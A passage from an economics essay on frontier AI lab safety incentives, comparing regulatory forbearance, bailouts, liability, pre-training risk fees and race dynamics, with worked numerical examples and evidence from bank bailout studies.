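In the same model, companies have a reason to want strict rules. If the law requires the developer to reach a safety level of 0.5 and its partner to reach 1.0, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Both would gain if both spent more on safety, but without a law neither can trust the other to do so. If a regulator excused one company, it would hurt the other.

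Backfiring may not be common. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one provider that supplies several competing firms and found that minimum safety standards raised spending on safety, whether they applied to the provider or to the firms. Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier model's stylised cost of safety and its lack of competition between the firms that adapt the technology. Tsoy's model is closer to an ordinary market, but it covers only lower-impact errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. It also assumes that more training data reliably makes such errors rarer, which is less plausible for an accident that has never happened and for which there is little data.

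### Optimistic founders who would also die

The simple model assumes that a lab knows how dangerous its product might be. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in frontier AI, a young industry with many venture-backed companies. Experts disagree so widely that an optimist can find some who agree. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought such fears were overblown. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, accepts that the risks are real but has argued that the right way to deal with them is to "ship product and learn".

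Suppose the founders believe that a dangerous model has a 0.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe after release, when the true figure is 2 percent. Under a lenient regulator, this error cuts the most they will pay for the safety step from $2.0 billion to $0.2 billion. Under a strict one, it cuts that amount only from $4.4 billion to about $4.0 billion, because founders who doubt that the model would hurt anyone can still believe that the regulator will block it. Optimism that the regulator would find nothing wrong is more damaging, since it also weakens their fear of a halt.

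In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, too, charging an optimistic developer after harm occurs does not deter it enough, because it underestimates what it will owe. The government could adjust a tax to offset this optimism if it knew what the developer believed, but developers would have reason to feign pessimism, since pessimists would pay less. A limit on sales avoids this problem because it applies whatever the developer believes.

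Besides losing money, founders and their families would suffer personally in a catastrophe, and no bailout could make up for that. This is a reason to expect more care than the simple model predicts, especially from a lab that expects a bailout. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before a wider release. Guerreiro and colleagues cite this as the kind of voluntary test that their model predicts from a developer that bears some of the harm itself.

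Fear of personal harm restrains a founder only partly, because a founder who would suffer as much as everyone else still counts only one person's share of a loss that falls on billions. Even someone who cares about other people may accept a small chance of disaster for a large enough prize. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recalls the fear in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American bomb project, at first thought it better to live under the Nazis than to take any such chance. He later settled on a limit of about three in a million, and the project continued.

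### Competition as the real cause

Labs may skimp on safety because they fear being overtaken, whatever they expect from the government. In a post for Oxford Law Blogs (2025), Friedman attributed their underinvestment to a combination of three factors, none of which is an expected bailout: labs are judgment-proof, they are in a race, and regulation moves more slowly than the technology.

Polborn shows how much a race alone can reduce safety. Several players develop a risky technology, and each chooses how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, which improves a player's chance of winning but raises the chance of a catastrophe that harms everyone. Because the risk depends on the player with the loosest restrictions, a more cautious player gives up some chance of winning without making the world any safer, and so has an incentive to loosen too. In any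 stable outcome, all players choose the same level of restriction, and the player who most wants to win determines which levels are possible.

Suppose two players are level and even a slight edge would almost guarantee victory. One player can go from an even chance of winning to near certainty by loosening its restrictions a little, which adds only a little risk. The other player then does the same. If the edge is decisive enough, both end up with no restrictions, even if each thinks a catastrophe is vastly worse than losing.

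More competitors would help in this model, because a small advantage matters less in a crowded field. Having only two competitors is often the worst case. The gain from loosening is proportional to 0.25 with two equal players, compared with 0.09 with ten.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the opposite conclusion about additional firms. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In this model, unlike the previous one, safety takes resources away from speed. Each firm divides limited resources between the two, and when the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to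 favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

In both models, a single developer would be safer than two. The models differ on the effect of adding more developers, which depends on whether safety mainly reduces power or mainly costs money. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up development and, when there are few firms, makes it safer. Government money given to labs before any accident might therefore improve safety, unlike a promise to cover their losses afterwards.

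Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, separate the effect of competition from the effect of harm that a firm doesn't pay for. They begin with a single firm deciding when to release an AI system that may be unsafe. If customers gain two dollars for every dollar of the firm's profit, the firm ignores two-thirds of the benefit, so it will choose the right date if it also doesn't pay for two-thirds of the harm. Unpaid harm therefore doesn't always distort the decision. But a lab worth $1 trillion that does $50 trillion of harm would leave 98 percent of it unpaid, and its customers would have to gain $49 for each dollar of profit to offset that.

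Even when this balance is right, two competing firms may both release too early if the first to release keeps a larger share of the market, although together they would earn more by waiting. Choi and colleagues find this more likely when the two systems closely resemble each other, as many AI models do. Sometimes each firm releases early only because it expects the other to. Competition can also make firms release too late, when each would rather let its rival discover the dangers.

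These models show that labs can be careless even when they expect neither a bailout nor a lenient regulator. Competition also makes some forms of safety spending more attractive. In Tsoy's model, the firms that buy access to an AI model spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit, because fewer costly accidents give each firm an advantage over its rivals. The firms pay for these accidents themselves, whereas a lab racing to be first gets no similar reward for preventing a catastrophe that would harm everyone.

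The two protections still matter when labs compete, though. If the $3 billion safety step also delays the release by two months, and a rival takes $5 billion of business in that time, the full cost is $8 billion. A lab that would pay at most $4.4 billion then skips the step, even with no protection. If the regulator makes every lab take the step, no lab loses customers to a rival, and the cost falls back to $3 billion. If the regulator excuses one lab, the others face the $5 billion loss again. A lab that expects leniency towards a rival can therefore have reason to cut its own safety spending. Rivals in another country may be outside the regulator's jurisdiction, in which case even strict enforcement at home would not remove the pressure to skip the step.

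A rival also makes a halt more expensive, because customers who cannot get the new model will go elsewhere, and some will not come back. If this doubles the cost of a halt to $100 billion, a lab with no protection will pay up to $8.4 billion, just enough to justify the $8 billion step. That limit would fall to $8.0 billion if the lab were sure of a rescue, and to $2.0 billion if it were sure of leniency, the same as if it had no rivals.

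## Why harm that cannot be undone changes the comparison

Because a lab is judgment-proof, its owners lose no more money in a catastrophe that does $50 trillion of damage than in one just large enough to ruin the lab. This leads to an argument that regulatory leniency is the more dangerous protection when the worst harms are permanent:

1. Penalties after an accident deter a lab only up to what it can lose.
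2. An AI catastrophe could do far more harm than that.
3. Most of the pressure to prevent the worst harms must therefore come from rules that apply beforehand.
4. Forbearance removes those rules, while a bailout removes only a penalty that was already too small.
5. Forbearance therefore distorts a lab's choices more.

The argument is strongest for the most extreme harms. For smaller accidents, an expected bailout can matter as much as expected leniency, or more. The argument also assumes that effective rules exist for an official to set aside.

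### Paying for harm or following rules

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that help decide whether to control a danger through liability, which makes people pay for the harm they do, or through regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct limits on what people may do.

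These considerations conflict for frontier AI. A lab usually knows more about its own model than an official does, which favours liability. But the lab could not pay for the damage from a pandemic, and if an anonymous attacker used AI to design the virus, the victims might never find out whose model was used.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, had already put the trade-off into mathematical form. Each firm knows how much harm, h, it would do in an accident. The regulator knows only how harm varies across firms, so it sets one standard of care for all of them. Under liability, a firm chooses the care x that minimises

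x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where p(x) is again the probability of an accident, q is the chance that victims sue, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. If q or y is low, the firm takes too little care. A regulatory standard works regardless of both, but it fits only the average firm. The safest firms have to spend too much, and the most dangerous ones can spend too little.

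Suppose a firm spending x million dollars on care has an accident with probability 1/(1 + x), and victims always sue. Half the firms could do $49 million of harm and half could do $289 million. Ideally, the safer firms would spend $6 million each and the more dangerous ones $16 million. If the regulator had to rely on a single standard, the best one would be $12 million. The table shows how a dangerous firm behaves when liability is combined with the standard that works best alongside it.

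| Firm's assets | Chance of a bailout | Best standard | Spending if the regulator enforces it | Spending if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $196 million | None | $6 million | $13 million | $13 million |
| $196 million | Even | $12 million | $12 million | $8.9 million |
| $49 million | None | $12 million | $12 million | $6 million |
| $49 million | Even | $12 million | $12 million | $3.9 million |

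Without a bailout, the richer firm spends $13 million only because it fears liability, so leniency makes no difference to it. An expected bailout weakens that fear, and the regulator should then double the standard, even though safer firms will have to spend twice what they should. The poorer firm's spending depends much more on the regulator. It spends $12 million under an enforced standard whether or not it expects a bailout, but half as much if it expects leniency instead. Shavell proved more generally that when assets are low enough, liability adds nothing to the best standard. A lab that might cause harm many times greater than its assets resembles the poorer firm.

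Shavell noted that regulation is limited by the authority's ability to devise suitable rules, and that a firm that obeys them does not pay for the harm that remains. A lab that passes every test may still build riskier models than it would if it bore the whole risk. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, which discusses disasters such as oil spills, recommends a mix of tools, but with stronger liability and much of the responsibility for safety shifted from regulators to firms. This approach is more promising for an oil company that can pay for its spills than for a lab that could never pay for the harm from a pandemic.

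### Penalties beyond a lab's assets

Some penalties don't depend on what a lab owns. Shavell considered making a related company, such as a parent, pay as well, and threatening the people responsible with prison. A manager of a bankrupt lab could still fear prison, although criminal penalties are costly for society to impose.

A government could also require labs to buy insurance. If insurers can observe how careful a lab is and set its premium accordingly, insurance gives the lab the right incentive. If they can't, compulsory insurance may make the lab less careful, because it no longer risks losing even its own assets. Private insurers can also go bankrupt, so they could not credibly cover trillions of dollars of damage.

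Courts could also punish smaller accidents more heavily. Trout describes a proposal by Gabriel Weil to add punitive damages when a lab causes a harm that tends to accompany an uninsurable risk. For example, a lab that briefly lost control of a model might owe far more than the damage it did. Trout doubts that courts could estimate well how such harms relate to uninsurable risks, and suspects that labs might find it less risky to invest in powerful legal teams than in safety. If Weil's approach worked, bailouts would matter more, because a state that paid the extra damages would remove a penalty intended to prevent catastrophes.

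### Three sizes of harm

Liability can deter even permanent harm if the lab can afford the damages. If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a drug and someone dies, the lab can pay damages, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to be careful.

Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion can take a safety step that cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point.

| | $100 billion of harm | $5 trillion of harm | Human extinction |
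|---|---|---|---|
| What the step is worth to everyone | $1 billion | $50 billion | More than anyone could pay |
| What it is worth to owners who expect no help | $1 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion, plus what they would pay to protect their own lives |
| What it is worth to owners who see an even chance that the state will bear their loss | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | The same as without help |

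A lab that can pay for $100 billion of harm has the right incentive unless someone else offers to pay. Any state help creates a gap between the harm the lab causes and what it pays. Because the lab is solvent, that help would probably be relief for victims that the government never recovers, rather than a conventional rescue. Leniency affects the lab's incentives less here, because a lab that gets its model past a lenient regulator is still liable for all the harm the model does.

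If the harm came to $5 trillion, a rich state could borrow enough to compensate the victims, but the lab could not. The step is worth $10 billion to the owners, so a bailout could remove at most that much of their incentive to take it. Rules would have to supply the other $40 billion of incentive, and a lenient regulator would not apply them. This supports the argument that expected leniency weakens care more than an expected bailout does. But if officials can rarely detect a dangerous model, an expected bailout may weaken care more, as in the earlier example of a regulator that caught only one in ten.

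Extinction would make a bailout meaningless, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. Trout observes that even short of extinction, governments are themselves judgment-proof against existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future.

Nobody expects a bailout after extinction, but expecting one after a smaller disaster can still raise the chance of extinction, because the same precaution often guards against both. Suppose a dangerous model has a 2 percent chance of causing a smaller disaster that the state could cover and a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction. If the owners expected no bailout and considered only their own money, they would pay up to $2.1 billion for a safety step that makes the model ten percentage points less likely to be dangerous. If they were sure of rescue from the smaller disaster, they would pay only $0.1 billion. A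 lab that skipped a $1 billion step for this reason would raise the chance of extinction by one in 10,000.

### Founders would die too

Founders have a personal reason to avoid extinction, and neither expected bailouts nor expected leniency removes it. But their survival is a tiny part of what is at stake. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, not counting future generations. Suppose a founder values their own life at $100 billion. A step that lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point is then worth $1 billion to the founder and $800 trillion to everyone together.

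Fear for their own lives makes founders less likely to ignore an obvious danger of extinction. It does less to stop them from taking a small risk of extinction that they may think is worth accepting, so an outside authority can help most with these smaller risks.

### Permanent damage from bank crises

Bank crises can also do damage that no later payment reverses. A worker who loses a job in a deep recession may earn less for decades, and some people's health never recovers. If expected bailouts make such crises more likely, they also cause permanent harm, and in this respect they differ from forbearance only in degree.

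How much of the harm can be undone matters, though. After a bank crisis, governments can change the rules, replace the managers and help many of the people who suffered. They can do nothing after extinction, and they might be able to do very little after a loss of control over AI.

Banking regulation also supports the argument's reliance on rules. A large bank cannot pay for the recession it helps to cause, so authorities require it to hold capital beforehand instead of relying on damages afterwards. Supervisors who waive the requirement remove that protection when it is most useful.

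### Models that a lab can and cannot withdraw

A lab can sometimes reverse a dangerous release. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. If the lab keeps the weights on its own computers and sells only access, it can switch the model off when problems appear. An official who allowed the release can also reconsider and order the lab to stop.

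If a lab publishes a model's weights, people around the world can copy them, and neither the lab nor the government can get every copy back. Theft has the same result. Leniency about publishing weights is therefore riskier than leniency about selling access to the same model. A model that the lab can switch off may still cause lasting harm, because a virus that someone designed with its help would keep spreading after the shutdown.

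### Charging for the risk in advance

A fee can restore much of the missing incentive if the lab pays it before anything goes wrong. Suppose a training run has a one-in-10,000 chance of leading to $50 trillion of damage. The lab could never pay the damages, but it could pay a fee equal to the expected harm, $5 billion. If extra safety work halved the risk, the fee would fall to $2.5 billion, so the lab would have reason to do the work if it cost less than the $2.5 billion saved.

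Trout's 2024 proposal is a government insurance program built on such fees. Any developer that trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of its methods, would have to take part. A government agency would estimate the damage from various disasters. Experts, including people at the labs, would estimate the probability of each disaster in a regular survey.

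Trout would encourage honest answers with a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own estimates and predict what other people will answer. They earn more for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. For example, if the group predicted that 15 percent of respondents would put the risk above one in 10,000, and 30 percent did, that 30 percent would earn a bonus. In theory, people maximise their payment by being honest if they believe enough of the others are honest too.

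A lab would still want to understate the danger in order to lower its fee. Trout suggests ignoring a lab's own answers when calculating its fee, so that they affect only its competitors' fees. Independent experts would make up most of the panel, and the government would fine labs that colluded.

The fees would help pay for safety research. Labs would choose projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with many backers. Under the standard formula for this kind of matching, four labs that gave $1 million each would bring a project's total to $16 million, while a single lab that gave $4 million would attract no public money.

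The main difficulty is setting the right price. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, pointed out that a tax requires the state to estimate expected harm in advance, while liability requires injurers to pay only for harm that occurs. In his model, the state should use liability fully and add a tax only to make up for harms that never lead to a lawsuit. A tax has much more to make up for when a lab cannot pay, but the probabilities needed to set it are also hardest to estimate for disasters that have never happened.

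Extinction is especially hard to price. If it is counted as an $80 quadrillion loss, even a one-in-10,000 chance of it would call for a fee of $8 trillion, which would amount to a ban.

Fees charged before training protect better against bailouts than against forbearance, because a later rescue does not change what a lab has already saved or paid. But the fee works only if someone enforces it, and an official who fears losing a technological race can set it too low or excuse a favoured lab from paying.

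### The value of waiting

An irreversible decision can be worth postponing even if going ahead would do more good than harm on average. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed this idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Flooding a valley for a dam cannot be undone, but a government that preserves the valley can still allow the dam later, when people know more about what the valley is worth. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict such activities to some extent. The benefit of waiting to learn more before making an irreversible commitment is called quasi-option value, a term the OECD uses in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis.

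Suppose a lab wants to publish a model's weights. This would bring $10 billion of benefits this year and $40 billion in later years. There is also a 5 percent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publication would lead to $600 billion of damage that nobody could stop. Publishing now is worth

10 + 40 − 0.05 × 600 = $20 billion

on average, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

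Now suppose that a year of testing would show whether the model is dangerous. The regulator could then allow publication only if it was safe. Waiting would give up this year's benefits but would be worth

0.95 × 40 = $38 billion.

If the regulator waited without learning anything and then allowed publication, the result would be worth $10 billion. The information is therefore worth $28 billion, which exceeds the $10 billion lost by waiting. A regulator that could require the tests but let the lab publish at once would give up a net gain of $18 billion.

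### The case for strategic forbearance

People who want fewer rules also appeal to option value. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation, recommended "strategic forbearance" on AI in comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It wants authorities to enforce existing laws, such as those on fraud, discrimination and product safety, and postpone detailed AI rules while they gather evidence. It also wants agencies to use waivers, pilot programs and conditional approvals so that companies can release AI systems and officials can observe the results.

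Most of this leniency means not writing new rules yet, which is not forbearance in the banking sense, but a waiver that lets a lab skip a required safety test would be forbearance.

The two sides disagree about what is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning favours restraint if a release could do permanent damage and the government could lift a restriction later. ICLE worries that the restriction itself will last, arguing that a bad rule keeps the force of law while a bad product fails in the market. It cites telecommunications research finding that rigid rules delayed digital networks and mobile phones.

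The OECD notes that policy costs, like harm, can be irreversible, for instance when they pay for equipment that has only one purpose. A lab cannot recover what it spends to comply with a rule that the government later repeals, and a start-up that closes because of the rule may never reopen. *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) relates the environmental concept of option value to similar work on business investment, where a company that cannot recover its spending may also gain by waiting.

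The earlier example shows how much depends on this. Suppose the lab only sells access to its model. If the model proves dangerous, the lab can withdraw it after a year, and the damage is $20 billion instead of $600 billion. Immediate release is now worth

10 + 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 20 = $47 billion,

which beats the $38 billion from waiting. ICLE's advice suits a release like this, and it suits many everyday uses of AI even better. It does not suit the publication of weights that might help someone make a biological weapon.

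Waiting also has to produce information to be worthwhile. If a year of tests would reveal nothing about the model, publishing the weights now would be worth $20 billion and waiting only $10 billion. ICLE expects useful evidence to come from real-world use, which is plausible for a faulty hiring tool or medical program. But years of trouble-free use might reveal little about the risk of a rare catastrophe, and the first clear evidence could be the catastrophe itself. Releasing the model to a few users can provide some evidence at lower risk, as long as the lab keeps control of the weights.

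ICLE recommends that future AI regulations include expiry dates and regular reviews. These provisions would weaken its case for delay, because lawmakers could undo a mistaken rule within a few years, although the money already spent on compliance would still be lost.

ICLE's main precedent is a 2004 American law on commercial human spaceflight. Until 2023, Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating spacecraft design for passenger safety unless there was a serious incident. Companies had to warn passengers of the risks in writing and get their consent, and they could still be sued for damages. ICLE credits this approach with helping a commercial space industry grow while regulators gathered flight data.

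A spacecraft accident, however, mainly threatens people who agreed to fly, and investigators can learn from it before the next launch. The 2004 law also left the administration its power to license launches and protect the public on the ground. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would hurt are in the same position as that public.

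## Evidence that expecting a rescue changes risk-taking

No AI lab has yet caused a catastrophe and been bailed out, so most of the evidence on expected rescues comes from banks. This evidence is hard to interpret because governments rescue banks that are already in trouble, so rescued banks will look riskier than others even if the prospect of a rescue never influenced them. The best studies account for this, and most conclude that protected banks take more risk. Economists have also shown, mainly in theory, that some promises of rescue can make a firm more careful.

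### Banks that expected help

*Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2012) studies German banks from 1995 to 2006. In an average year, about 8 percent of them were in distress, meaning the authorities thought they could not survive without support. Roughly three-quarters of the distressed banks received new capital, and the rest had to merge with healthier ones. The capital came from insurance funds run by the banks' own associations, not from the government.

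Dam and Koetter first estimated how likely each bank was to receive capital if it got into trouble. They relied partly on regional circumstances that should have had little to do with how a bank lent. For example, rescues were rarer around state elections and more common in states where the funds had recently saved a large share of troubled banks. They then tested whether banks that were more likely to be rescued got into distress more often.

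Banks took more risk when they thought a rescue was more likely. Raising the expected chance of a rescue by two standard deviations raised the chance of distress from 6.6 to 9.4 percent. A longer working paper, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (2011), covered 3,517 banks and found an increase from 6.2 to 9.9 percent. In that paper, the expected chance of a rescue rose from roughly 38 to 89 percent.

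The working paper also tested whether supervisors could weaken the link between expected rescue and risk-taking. Warnings did not weaken it, but measures aimed directly at managers, such as dismissing them, did. Penalties on the bank weakened it somewhat. A rescue in which managers lose their jobs therefore seems to encourage less risk-taking than one that leaves them in place.

These results depend on the assumption that regional politics affects rescues but does not directly affect lending. Local politicians often sit on the boards of German savings banks, so they might also push a bank into risky loans.

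A change in the law provided a test that depends less on this assumption. Until 2001, a government guarantee protected every German savings bank. Commercial banks complained that this gave savings banks an unfair advantage, and a legal challenge under European Union subsidy rules ended the guarantees in July 2001, with a transition period until 2005. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2010) used the accounts of 87,702 business borrowers to examine the loans of 452 savings banks before and after the decision.

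After the decision, the savings banks lent to safer companies. The average borrower's Z-score, a measure of financial health that is higher for safer firms, rose by 7.5 percent. The average amount lent to a borrower fell by 17.2 percent, and borrowers paid about 0.46 percentage points more in interest. The banks dropped some risky customers and became stricter with new ones. Savings banks that had been riskier beforehand changed more.

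Germany went through a recession in 2002 and 2003, and borrowers became riskier at other German banks, which had never had the guarantee. A general turn towards caution therefore cannot explain the change at the savings banks. But the savings banks kept their associations' insurance funds, so the study measures the effect of losing only one layer of protection.

*Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* reached the opposite conclusion about the same reform. It found that the savings banks' borrowing costs rose because the Landesbanken, the regional wholesale banks they were tied to, passed on their own higher costs. This lowered the savings banks' expected future profits, and they took more risk. Gropp and colleagues' finding is hard to dismiss because they had data on individual borrowers, but they could match each borrower only to a group of five to 12 banks. Their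 data also came mostly from the transition years, when the guarantee still covered some new debt.

### Approval without money

In late 2008 the US Treasury offered to buy shares in banks that applied for help. Duchin and Sosyura (2012), in *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, tracked 521 publicly traded banks, a sample that excluded 17 of the largest. In this sample, 416 banks applied and the government approved 329.

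The approved banks did not lend noticeably more than the banks the government turned down, but they lent to riskier customers. Their approval rate for mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income rose by 4.9 percentage points compared with the refused banks. They also moved money from safe securities, such as Treasury bonds, into riskier ones. Relative to the refused banks, their ratio of capital to assets, which regulators watched closely, improved by 13.6 percent, but their default risk rose by 21.4 percent because they chose riskier assets within categories that the capital rules treated alike.

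Fifty-one banks were approved for bailout money but never took it. Their risk rose about as much as that of the banks that did, so neither the cash nor the conditions attached to it can be the main cause. Duchin and Sosyura think approval signaled that the government would probably protect the bank again. A refusal would have sent the opposite signal, and the share of risky mortgages did fall at the refused banks. Part of the gap between approved and refused banks may therefore exist because the refused banks no longer expected help and became more careful.

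The Treasury did not choose banks at random, and it may have picked some that were about to become riskier anyway. Duchin and Sosyura compared banks in similar financial condition and used banks' connections to members of the House finance committees to predict which ones would win approval. This reduces the selection problem, but well-connected banks might have lent differently for other reasons. The study also covers only a short period around a severe crisis.

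A rescue does not always lead the bank that receives it to take more risk. Duchin and Sosyura cite research on Germany by Allen Berger and colleagues, who found that banks took less risk after compulsory capital support. That support went to the weakest 7 percent of banks, which could then expect the authorities to watch them closely, whereas approval under the American program was a sign of confidence in a bank. The German findings are compatible with each other, because banks may take more risk when they expect a rescue and less after receiving one.

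### Having more to lose

Deposit insurance gives banks a reason to gamble with their depositors' money, but the American system worked well for most of its first fifty years, until serious trouble began in the early 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, attributed the change to a decline in franchise value, the future profit a bank loses if it closes. While competition was weak, banks could expect years of good profits and had little reason to risk them, but they had less to lose as competition increased. Keeley tested this on 85 large American banking companies between 1970 and 1986 and found that lower franchise value went with greater risk.

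A promise of rescue can also reduce risk-taking by raising a bank's franchise value, which is the value to its owners of keeping it in business. Suppose a bank owes $100 billion, and a government guarantee persuades its lenders to accept an interest rate half a percentage point lower. The bank saves $500 million a year. If its owners would lose that saving when the bank fails, they have another reason to keep it safe.

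Whether this outweighs moral hazard depends partly on whether lenders can see how much risk a bank takes. *Government Guarantees, Transparency, and Bank Risk-taking* (Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2016) models a bank whose risk is visible to only some of its lenders. Those lenders charge more as soon as the bank becomes less careful. If they hold most of the debt, a guarantee makes the bank riskier because it removes this penalty. If most lenders cannot see the risk, there is little penalty to remove, so the guarantee mainly makes borrowing cheaper, and the bank becomes more careful because it has more to lose.

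This could help explain why the two German studies disagree. If few lenders were watching the savings banks, ending the guarantee would have reduced the banks' profits without making anyone monitor them more closely. However, Gropp and colleagues found signs that some lenders were paying attention. Soon after the announcement, investors demanded higher interest on savings banks' bonds but not on other banks' bonds.

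The benefit disappears if the promise extends to shareholders. They control the risk, so protecting them from its consequences always makes the bank in the model less careful. The benefit also disappears if the bank can choose how much to borrow. A guarantee makes debt more attractive, so the bank borrows more and then takes more risk. A guarantee can therefore improve safety only if rules limit the bank's debt.

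### Bad luck and misconduct

A government can also limit its promise to disasters that the firm did not cause. *Bank Bailouts* (Levy Yeyati and Cordella, 1999) shows that if a central bank commits in advance to rescuing banks only after an outside shock, such as a recession, the increase in the banks' franchise value (the value of their expected future profits) can more than offset the moral hazard.

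Suppose a firm will earn $10 billion in future profits if it survives. A recession has a 30 percent chance of ruining it, however careful it is. A precaution would cut the chance that it fails through its own mistakes by ten percentage points.

| What the firm expects | What the precaution is worth to it |
|---|---|
| No rescue | $0.7 billion |
| Rescue from a recession, but not from its own mistakes | $1.0 billion |
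| An even chance of rescue from any failure | $0.35 billion |

Without a rescue, the precaution is useless to the firm in a recession, because the firm will fail anyway. If a rescue promise covers only recessions, careful management always benefits the firm. A promise that covers every failure halves the value of the precaution, because it protects careless firms too.

The government must be able to tell careless failures from bad luck. If officials would mistake 40 percent of careless failures for bad luck, the precaution would be worth only $0.6 billion under the narrower promise, less than with no promise. In this example, the promise encourages care only if officials make that mistake less than 30 percent of the time, which is also the chance of a recession. The FDIC faced the same difficulty in the 1980s when it tried to help only farm banks hurt by the economy rather than by bad management.

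A war that cut off an AI lab's supply of advanced chips would fairly clearly be bad luck. If a foreign intelligence service stole the lab's model, it would be harder to judge whether that was bad luck, because the lab's own security affects how likely theft is.

A firm's bad luck can also come from other firms' mistakes. In *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance* (Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski, 2014), one bank's failure can bring down another that has lent carefully, and this threat makes both banks less careful. The paper compares this to watching one's cholesterol on a plane that is likely to crash. A government that stops the first failure from spreading protects the careful bank and so gives it more reason to be careful.

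Suppose that each of two banks in this model would choose a 10 percent chance of failing through bad loans if the other bank's failure could not hurt it. If one bank's failure would bring down the other half the time, each bank checks its loans less carefully, and that chance rises to 18 percent. A guaranteed rescue of any failing bank would stop failures from spreading. The chance of failing through bad loans would then fall to 14.5 percent if the failed bank's owners kept only 5 percent of the profit they would have made from success, but rise to 28 percent if they kept 20 percent. A rescue can therefore increase care when failures spread easily and the failed firm's owners keep very little.

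Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski point out that a car company's bankruptcy usually helps its competitors. An AI lab that failed for lack of customers would probably help its rivals too. A lab that caused a disaster might instead turn the public against the whole industry, as nuclear companies feared after Three Mile Island. Paying that lab's debts would then do little for its rivals, which would need assurance that they could stay in business if they had been careful.

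### Firms that fear bankruptcy

Outside finance, researchers have studied whether struggling companies neglect safety. Trout's 2025 review reports that firms with low operating margins have been found to have less safe products or more workplace injuries, citing a 1990 study of airlines by Nancy Rose and a 2003 study of workplace safety by Randall Filer and Devra Golbe. Similarly, Ohlrogge found that companies broke their pollution limits more often as bankruptcy approached.

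These findings fit Evans and Gilpatric's model, in which a firm that mainly fears poor profits cuts safety spending to stay in business. They also fit a simpler explanation, that a struggling company may want to pay for repairs or training but be unable to borrow the money. More money could make the company safer under either explanation, but a company that could not borrow might make the repairs as soon as it had the cash, without any promise about what would happen if it failed.

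Evans and Gilpatric would require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. Trout objects that this could make financial distress worse. A firm with $12 billion in assets has a wide margin if the minimum is $5 billion, but if the minimum is $11 billion, a modest loss could force it to close. With the same assets, the firm would have more reason to worry about its profits and might spend less on safety. The objection is sound if the rule closes a firm as soon as it falls below the minimum. A rule that gave the firm time to raise money would create less pressure.

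An AI lab that no longer feared bankruptcy might rush less, but only under certain conditions. Suppose a lab is worth $20 billion to its owners and is short of cash. Two more months of testing would lower the chance of a ruinous accident by five percentage points, which is worth $1 billion to the owners, but would raise the chance of running out of money by ten percentage points, an expected loss of $2 billion. Because the expected loss from waiting is larger than the gain, the lab releases its model at once.

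If the government promised a loan to cover the delay, the $2 billion cost would largely disappear, and the lab would do the tests. If the promise also covered the cost of an accident, the owners would have no financial reason to wait for the tests. If a rival would take $1.5 billion of business during the two-month delay, the lab would release the model immediately even with the loan.

Relief from commercial pressure therefore helps much more when a lab is rushing to survive than when a well-funded lab is rushing to stay ahead. Gropp and colleagues found that the German savings banks, which were reasonably profitable and did not compete with each other, became more careful when they lost their protection. This suggests that financial security will not necessarily make a healthy firm cautious. A government that wants to use money to slow a lab down would do better to pay for specific tests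 before a release than to promise general support.

### From banks to AI labs

Some of the findings from banking do not seem specific to banks. Executives anywhere may take more risk if they expect to keep their jobs after a rescue, so Dam and Koetter's finding about action against managers probably applies to labs. The response of the 51 banks that won approval but took no money suggests that a government could affect a lab's behaviour without spending anything, by declaring the lab too important to lose.

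The gap between the American banks' capital ratios and their actual risk may be even more relevant to AI. Regulators have measured bank capital for decades, and banks still found ways to take risks that the ratios did not capture. Tests for dangerous AI models are much newer. A lab that expected a rescue could pass every required test while spending less on preventing dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for.

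Other findings depend on how banks raise money. The average bank in Duchin and Sosyura's sample got about 80 percent of its funds from core deposits, which are stable deposits from ordinary customers. An AI lab has no depositors, and if it raises most of its money by selling shares, lenders have little reason to monitor it. A guarantee for its lenders would then remove little discipline, and it would save the lab too little interest to raise franchise value much. The important question for such a lab is whether its shareholders expect to keep anything after a disaster.

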